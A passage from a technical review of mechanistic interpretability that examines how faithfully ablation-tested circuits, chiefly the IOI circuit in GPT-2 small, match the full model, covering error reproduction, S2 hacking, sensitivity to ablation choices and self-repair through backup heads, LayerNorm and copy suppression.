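When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons instead, the difference rose to between 27 and 29 points, but few of the same neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. They didn't test the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which consists only of attention heads, so that circuit may still be specific to its task. But their result shows that comparing a circuit with random parts of a model cannot establish that the circuit is specific to one task.

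### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

An explanation of what a model does should account for its wrong answers as much as its right ones. The wrong answers are also a convenient test, because a circuit that simply performs the task well will not reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues built their evaluation on this idea.

They fix a list of candidate answers for each prompt and define the model's choice as the candidate with the highest logit. For IOI the candidates are the two names. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the full model's choice and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's. They then compute two rates of agreement, one for the prompts that the model gets right and one for those it gets wrong:

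$$A_{\text{ok}} = P\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y\big), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P\big(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \ne y\big)$$

When the model makes an error, the circuit gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer. Any other answer, including the correct one, counts as a disagreement.

The two rates need to be kept separate because GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 IOI test prompts. A circuit that reproduced none of those errors could still agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts.

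Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which they call the manual circuit, and three that they extracted automatically. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the circuit's output distribution stays close to the model's. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every edge from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. With mean ablation, the four circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly and on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it answered incorrectly.

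| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness score (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced: mean ablation | Errors reproduced: resample ablation | Errors reproduced: optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

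The manual circuit proposed as an explanation of GPT-2 small had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Since there are only two candidate names, it must have given the correct one on the other 84.8% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The EAP-IG circuit did best, but it is large, with roughly a fifth of the model's edges.

The three automatic methods all aimed to match the model's output distribution and had no access to the correct answers, so the way they chose circuits is unlikely to explain why the circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers. The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap either. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the language model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to extract the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of the model's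 correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors. On IOI, giving errors half the total weight during extraction raised ACDC circuits' agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered their agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

#### Close calls

A more serious worry is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers have almost the same logit, so a small discrepancy between circuit and model can reverse the choice. The close logits might therefore explain the low agreement on errors, in which case the circuit would match the model just as poorly on correct answers that were equally close.

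Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer for which the difference between the model's top two logits was the same to within 0.1. For the manual circuit under mean ablation, agreement was 94.9% on the matched correct answers and 14.8% on the errors. A gap in agreement remained for every IOI circuit and every type of ablation, though for the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation it shrank from 57.4 to 39.5 points.

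On other tasks, close calls explain much more of the gap. With Llama-3.1 8B on the science questions and a circuit of 2% of the edges, agreement on correct answers was 80.0% overall but 46.7% on the matched prompts. Agreement on errors was 54.9%, so matching reversed the gap. With Gemma-2 2B on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes.

#### Adding what the circuit lacks

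The IOI gap persists after matching, so the manual circuit probably leaves out something that contributes to the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for it among 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular token position. They rewarded additions that reproduced more errors and penalised those that reduced correct agreement or made the circuit much larger. The final version added 63 heads at specified positions to the original 26.

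The model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts that were not used in the search. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended circuit 75.1%, but agreement on the prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. Almost any average would hide this net gain of 31 prompts out of 26,000.

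The extension evidently identifies which prompts the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gain, and neither fully explained it. The first was that adding any 63 heads would have helped. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to only between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. The second was that the extended circuit favours the subject's name a little more, and so is "wrong" more often. To test this, they added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, choosing it so that correct agreement fell by the same amount. Error agreement rose only to 20.4%.

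Some other remedies failed that control. When Zhang and colleagues took the substitute activations from prompts that the model gets wrong, circuits reproduced more IOI errors, but simply shifting the logits toward the subject worked at least as well. The extension itself did slightly worse on a later sample of 5,200 prompts, where correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit they had set for the search.

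Some of the missing heads carry information about the object in the sentence. For the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney" than to the correct answer, "Sara". The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Here, information from the object's position changes the S-inhibition heads' output, and the name movers then attend more to the subject.

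Zhang and colleagues traced this in the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they patched the altered output of the S-inhibition heads into the queries of the name movers in the original circuit, that circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced the information from the object's position with what it would be if the object were "snack", which restored the correct answer on 107. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads held at their earlier outputs, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. They do not know which property of the object matters.

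On some prompts, another omitted step contributes to the errors. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers retrieve it less readily. Patching this change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

#### Where the gap disappears

The contrast between right and wrong answers does not always appear. Zhang and colleagues also used a task in which a small four-layer transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and gets about 35% of prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Under resample ablation, both rates were 66.3%. Under optimal ablation, the same circuit's two rates differed by 29.9 points.

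A small gap can result from low correct agreement. For the manual circuit on this task, switching from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both agreement rates and the type of ablation for a range of circuit sizes.

#### What the test can establish

They describe the exact reproduction of errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit that is supposed to explain a model's behaviour. Someone could object to "necessary", because Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small finds the right name, and explaining that does not obviously require explaining the failures. The objection has some merit, but it would be stronger if the errors came from an unrelated part of the model. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues traced, the errors arise in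 the S-inhibition and name mover heads, whose workings the circuit is meant to explain, and the circuit leaves out some of what those heads respond to.

It is easier to show that the test is not sufficient. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fitted constant to the circuit's logit for each answer option. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The adjusted circuit matched the model better on both measures, but the adjustment added no information about how the model arrives at its answers.

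### What exact agreement would leave undecided

If a circuit passed all of these tests and gave exactly the same logits as the full model on every possible prompt, that result would rule out nearly every candidate researchers have proposed for IOI, including the manual circuit. It would also settle which function the circuit computes, so a researcher could use the circuit to predict the model's outputs without risk of error.

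Matching outputs would not settle how the model computes a function. Perfect outputs on XOR, for example, rule out none of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues counted. Comparing mistakes as well does not change this, because the two faulty XOR systems described earlier make the same mistake for different reasons.

When a circuit is tested by ablation, the final logits may be identical to the intact model's even though the information reaches them by a path that the intact model does not rely on.

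## When ablation gives a circuit a route the model does not use

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a case of this in the IOI circuit (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). The algorithm of Wang and colleagues assumes that only the subject's name occurs more than once, as in an ordinary IOI prompt. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts that also repeat the indirect object's name, which occurs twice in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts. A DoubleIO prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is still "Mary".

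The algorithm should fail on these prompts because its second step removes every name that occurs more than once. Both names do here, so it has nothing left to output. A system that followed the algorithm would have to guess, and its average logit difference should be close to zero.

| Measure | Ordinary IOI prompts | DoubleIO prompts | TripleIO prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
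| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit / model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small still prefers the correct name on both variants, but less strongly. Its average logit difference on TripleIO prompts corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1. The circuit's preference hardly changes, and its average on the same prompts corresponds to about 24 to 1. The gap between the two logit differences has grown from 0.37 to 1.95, so the circuit matches the model less closely on TripleIO, even though its faithfulness score is highest there.

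### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to a mechanism that they call S2 hacking. Wang and colleagues had included the duplicate token heads and induction heads in their circuit only at S2, the second occurrence of the subject. On a DoubleIO prompt, this restriction has the following consequences:

1. In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads can respond to both repetitions, that of "John" and that of "Mary".
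2. In the circuit test, mean ablation cuts every path into these heads except the one from S2. The repetition of "Mary" therefore has no effect on them.
3. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about only one repeated name, "John", and can suppress only that one.
4. The name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The circuit therefore suppresses whichever name stands at S2, rather than every repeated name. On all these prompts the name at S2 is the wrong answer, so the researchers supplied part of the solution themselves by choosing S2 as the only position where the circuit can detect a repetition. In the full model, signals about both names reach the S-inhibition heads, which is consistent with the model's logit difference falling as "Mary" occurs more often.

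The difference also appears in where the heads attend. Nainani and colleagues define a confidence ratio, which compares a head's attention to the token its role requires with its attention to the competing name. They use "functional faithfulness" to mean agreement between a head's ratio in the circuit and its ratio in the full model. S-inhibition head 8.6 lacks this agreement on the new prompts, because it attends mostly to S2 in the circuit but also attends to the repeated indirect object in the full model.

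Head 8.6 has the same weights in both cases but behaves differently because the ablation has changed its input. The faithfulness score uses only the final logits, so it cannot detect the difference. Functional faithfulness can, although attention is only part of what a head does. Two heads can attend to the same token and move different information from it.

### Whether the new prompts are a fair test

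A defender of the circuit can reasonably reply that Wang and colleagues never made a claim about such prompts. They set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences from 15 templates, and the circuit still recovers about 90% of the logit difference on ordinary IOI prompts. Nainani and colleagues did not show that the circuit's mechanism differs from the model's on these ordinary prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name, so there is no second repetition to miss.

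But the algorithm is a claim about how the model computes, and "remove every name that occurs more than once" also applies to sentences with two repeated names. On ordinary prompts it gives the same answer as "suppress the name at S2", so a good score on those prompts cannot support one rule over the other. If the defender restricts the algorithm to sentences with one repeated name, it only describes the model's behaviour on those sentences, and both rules fit that description.

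Nainani and colleagues looked for circuits for the two prompt variants and found that they reuse every node of the original circuit and add only 10 or 20 edges. The defence would be stronger if GPT-2 small used different components for the new prompts, because the old circuit could then be a complete account of a separate mechanism. The new circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.765 and 0.778, so they fell short of the model by less than 25%. The old circuit scored higher on the same prompts but was further from the model, overshooting it by 29% and 159%.

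Wang and colleagues evidently found heads that matter well beyond their own templates, but they missed some of the input to those heads. The S2 hacking result comes from a single study of one model, so it is unclear how often circuits behave like this.

The circuit's scope is also less clear than the reply requires. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model completed correctly, across two name orders and 15 wordings. The circuits clustered by prompt format, although many of the signals recurred across templates. So even for the ordinary task, a single circuit is something of a compromise between several.

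### What ablated components still contribute

It is natural to think of ablation as removing the complement, but the circuit still receives input from it. Take a component of the circuit at some token position, and let $c_j(x)$ be the output that an earlier component $j$ adds to the residual stream there on prompt $x$. During the test, the component reads from

$$r(x) = e(x) + \sum_{j \in C} c_j(x) + \sum_{j \notin C} \tilde{c}_j$$

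where $e(x)$ is the embedding and $\tilde{c}_j$ is the substitute for an ablated output. Under zero ablation the last sum disappears, but the other methods feed the circuit constants or values from other prompts. The outputs $c_j(x)$ of the circuit's own components can change too, since those components read from an altered stream themselves.

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information about the prompt and "spoofing" for the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. The false information can also conflict with information from the remaining components, putting the model into a state that never arose in training.

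To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they compare other substitutes with the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average distance between the full model's predictions and those of the model with one component fixed at the value $a$. If a researcher draws the substitute $A$ at random, without regard to the prompt, the expected damage is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

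because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Zero, mean and resample ablation all satisfy this condition. None of them conveys any more about the prompt than the optimal constant does, so deletion cannot account for the excess $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing.

On IOI, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP layer did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused at least two thirds of the damage even under mean ablation. The true share may be higher because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, every possible constant may convey something false.

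The choice of ablation method also matters for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation were 62% closer to the model than the best under mean ablation, and 88% closer than the best under resample ablation. Li and Janson also compared the manual IOI circuit with circuits they found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer to the model than the manual one, whereas under the other methods even circuits smaller than the manual one were 84% to 85% closer. They take this as support for optimal ablation because the manual circuit arguably contains the important components. But S2 hacking is a reason to doubt that the manual circuit also has the right connections.

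Li and Janson were concerned with spoofing that makes the model worse. S2 hacking is spoofing of their first kind, because the ablated model treats a DoubleIO prompt much like an ordinary one in which "Mary" occurs once, but here the false information improves the answer. Optimal ablation would not necessarily prevent this spoofing. Every DoubleIO prompt repeats the name, so a constant fitted to such prompts could imitate the missing signal, and the circuit's outputs might then match the model's. The circuit would still not be detecting the repetition, because the constant would supply the signal whether or not a particular sentence repeated the name.

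#### Other causes of scores above 1

A circuit can also overshoot because it leaves out components that favour the other answer. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentence openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". They built circuits from features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts from the model. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, a circuit of 65 features for this type of sentence had a faithfulness score of 3.48.

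Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably lacks many features that favour the comma. When they included weaker features, the score moved unevenly towards 1 and came close only with many hundreds of features in the circuit. Their formula averages the ratios for individual sentences, so a few sentences with small denominators may also have inflated the score.

In the IOI case too, the circuit lacks a signal that counts against the correct answer, the signal that "Mary" is a repeated name. But a researcher could not repair the circuit by subtracting a fixed amount from its logit difference, because the missing signal acts through the S-inhibition heads and its absence changes what heads inside the circuit do.

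### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six decisions behind any ablation test of a circuit, among them the kind of component to ablate, the substitute value and whether to distinguish token positions. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit:

- Using activations from individual ABC prompts instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components.
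- Ignoring the distinction between token positions also lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of ABC prompts raised it.
- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it substantially. An ablated edge delivers the substitute to one later component and leaves the others unaffected.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues think that ablating edges at those positions best represents the original hypothesis, and with that method the median score was well over 100%. If Wang and colleagues had seen this score, they might have included different edges.

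Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps to define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a program, so its true computation is known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge contributes only the position of each token to this calculation. Positions do not vary between inputs, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information, which makes the edge essential.

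Miller and colleagues found that three automatic search methods recovered this network's circuit perfectly when all three worked on edges and the results were compared with the edges needed under resample ablation. In earlier comparisons, the methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit. The published "true" circuit used in those comparisons consisted of the edges needed under zero ablation, while the methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it. Two of the methods also ablated whole components, so Miller and colleagues adapted them to work on edges, as the third already did.

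Both versions of that circuit are valid because they answer different questions, one of which includes how the network keeps track of position. Similarly, zero ablation on IOI tests for the components that make the model predict a name, while mean ablation treats that prediction as given. But different questions don't explain all the variation. Averaging over more ABC prompts also changed the score, though it does not obviously change the question.

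Later studies have mostly confirmed that the choice of ablation method matters. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to adapt language models to low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness on several languages when everything else was set to zero, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The study suggests that the high scores may reflect redundancy, or the benefit of removing other heads that had been interfering.

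But some measurements are much less sensitive to the choice of substitute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads to identify the backup heads of the IOI circuit, using four different substitutes, and scored each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on ablating heads one at a time scored from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. Rankings based on each head's effect when other heads are also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four substitutes.

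Some researchers now report this sensitivity as part of their results. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how the effect changes with the type of ablation, without assuming that one circuit is right for every type.

### When a search selects the circuit

Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand, from evidence about individual heads. An automatic search that keeps whichever parts give the best score has more chances to find routes that exist only under ablation. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with very few nonzero weights and searched them for small circuits, fixing every node outside the circuit at its mean activation. They preferred mean ablation to activation patching, which made good scores easier to achieve but gave less complete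 circuits.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated much of this work in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly with zero ablation. One task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with the right pronoun. In the full model, an attention head at the last token attends strongly to the name. In the extracted circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only the parts of the head's value vectors that respond to names, so the other tokens contribute almost nothing. According to the post, this mechanism was not available to the full model.

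The search even found a circuit for a nonsensical version of the task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a similar result on the real task.

A third experiment is closer to the DoubleIO case. The model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. In the prompts used to search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it must have been relying largely on the first name. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original prompts. Many of these circuits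 failed almost completely on same-gender prompts because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

The researcher concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. In reply to the post, another researcher suggested ablating different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them, including subsets chosen to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. A circuit that works only when the rest of the model is switched off would then fail. The choice of subsets needs some restrictions, because an unrestricted choice could break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise. For the IOI circuit on DoubleIO prompts, ablating a subset that leaves the paths from the second "Mary" intact might be enough to expose S2 hacking.

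## Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating a few heads can also reroute information, even if the rest of the model keeps running. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, to check whether they had overlooked any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects on it.

When they repeated their path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. They picked the eight backup name movers from these heads, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight attend to the indirect object and copy it, much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the subject's first occurrence, and one attends to the subject's second occurrence.

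*Conditional Co-Ablation* follows one backup head through the same kind of ablation. The head's direct effect on the logit difference was 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. The head already attended to the correct name before the ablation.

The negative name movers also changed after the ablation. They lowered the logit of the correct name less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. Wang and colleagues could not explain either change.

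### Measuring self-repair

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. The first, $\Delta\text{logit}$, is how much the logit of the correct next token changes when they ablate a head. The second, $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$, is how much the head's own direct effect on that logit changes. Then

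$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If nothing after the head responded to the ablation, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda replace its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text, which has a direct effect close to zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 logits that the ablation removed.

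Self-repair can be larger than the head's original direct effect, in which case ablating the head improves the prediction. It can also be negative for a helpful head, because later components that relied on the head's output may do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Since the formula gives only the net result, breakage in some components can hide repair elsewhere.

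### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues studied one task in one small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair during factual recall in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. A typical prompt was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". On each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token by substituting activations from 15 other prompts. They then compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token before and after the ablation.

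They had expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers, it was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

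Late MLP layers contributed to the compensation differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the model's most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablation had already reduced that logit, these layers lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from backup. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from an early component and a later one, and the early component contributes 5.

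| Later component | Intact output | Output after ablating the early component | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: always cancels the early component | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Backup: contributes only when the early component is missing | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |

In both cases the ablation leaves the output unchanged, and the formula gives a self-repair of 5. But the early component supplied all of the intact output in the backup case and had no net influence on it in the erasure case. The amount of self-repair is therefore a poor measure of how much the intact model depended on a component.

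In Chinchilla's middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more after early ablations, and MLP layers after late ones. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers, and the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation between prompts. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, and it could be just as high if every prompt had regained only half of its loss.

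### Self-repair on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text from a training corpus, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, to measure repair of something the head actually does.

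Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, though it usually did not fully restore their direct effect. The amount varied widely from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, a larger direct effect was not associated with a larger drop in the logit. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism could explain all these results, and they identified two that each explain part of the self-repair.

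#### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Some self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer of models where no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The only step left is LayerNorm, the rescaling of the residual stream just before the unembedding. LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. Let $S$ be this factor in the intact model and $S'$ the factor after the ablation. For a head with nothing else after it,

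$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where "logit" is the original logit of the correct token. A head that strongly predicts the right token tends to write in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

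Even a small change in length can produce self-repair. Suppose $S/S'$ is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 and self-repair is 0.19, even though no component has taken over the head's function. The rescaling multiplies the logits of all tokens by the same factor, so by itself it cannot change which token has the highest logit.

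The ablation method affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor fell on about 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been helping to predict it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over tokens, in many layers. They warn against treating this as precise. The percentages for single tokens were often extreme, so they capped them at 0 and 100 before averaging. They note that an average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm repaired more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity from a share of the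 direct effect.

LayerNorm may matter much less in other settings. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* intervened on individual neurons in four larger models as they judged statements true or false, and attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to LayerNorm.

#### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced the response of the late MLP layers to individual neurons. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure because the ablation removes the erasure as well as the head's contribution.

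A few neurons often did a large part of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, just before the final MLP layer, a single one of that layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron usually differed from case to case. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

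They give no overall share for anti-erasure because the figure would have depended too much on details of the experiment. Anti-erasure is also only part of what the MLP layer does. About 40% of the layer's neurons changed slightly after an ablation, and many of those changes cancelled out.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can produce anti-erasure too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what the negative name mover 10.7 does in GPT-2 small on ordinary web text:

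1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's logit, which gives other continuations such as "war" a better chance.

To test how much of the head's role copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities.

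In the IOI task, the name movers make the prediction that head 10.7 suppresses. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with no strongly predicted name to suppress. They then attend less to "Mary" and reduce the name's logit by less, which explains what Wang and colleagues had observed. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all the heads after the name movers and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

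The negative heads cannot account for the rest. The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and more when the name movers are missing. To find the signal behind this, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of the correct name. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so the backups must be reacting to something else in that output, which the researchers could not identify.

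The negative heads also back each other up. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, it leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. Self-repair can therefore preserve an effect that works against the correct answer.

### How much each mechanism restores

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these mechanisms into a single account. They studied IOI in larger models and ablated the heads that attend to the answer and raise its logit, which they call retrieval heads. Let $D$ be the direct effect on the logit difference that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ the amount by which the logit difference actually falls. Then

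$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the contribution of the final rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

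They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. After an ablation that removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only 0.12. One reason is that the small model can recover more by reducing suppression. Its suppressing heads normally lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model.

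These sums show which components changed, but a change in a component's direct effect does not prove that its response preserved the output. Gupta and colleagues tested this by ablating retrieval heads while fixing the outputs of other heads at their values from the intact run, so that those heads could not respond. They first fixed the selected backup heads, then the backup and suppressing heads together.

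| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the ablation did no damage on average until the experimenters stopped other heads from responding. (A negative fall is an improvement.) In Pythia-410M, blocking both kinds of response revealed almost all of the loss.

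The largest model's backup heads also protect it, although their response is hard to see in the totals. All the later heads outside the suppressing group together gained only 0.07 logits of direct effect, but holding the selected backups fixed caused a loss of 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes may cancel others', but they did not test this.

The trend with size is uneven, and each Pythia size is a single trained model, though Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in the OPT family. If the trend holds, self-repair is most misleading in small models, where researchers have done much of the detailed work on circuits.

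### What an ablation can show about a mechanism

A component may be important in the intact model even if ablating it barely changes the output. For example, the name movers do most of the copying in the intact GPT-2 small, but a researcher who looked only at the 5% drop after ablating them would conclude that the model hardly uses them. McGrath and colleagues see this as a problem for automatic searches, which often rank components by how much removing them changes the output.

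Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches. A search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the most important components matter far more than the rest. Since repair is usually incomplete, those components should still stand out, though they accept that a search could wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. Their argument seems right for the typical head on ordinary text, but it is less reassuring for a narrow task such as IOI, where repair was nearly complete.

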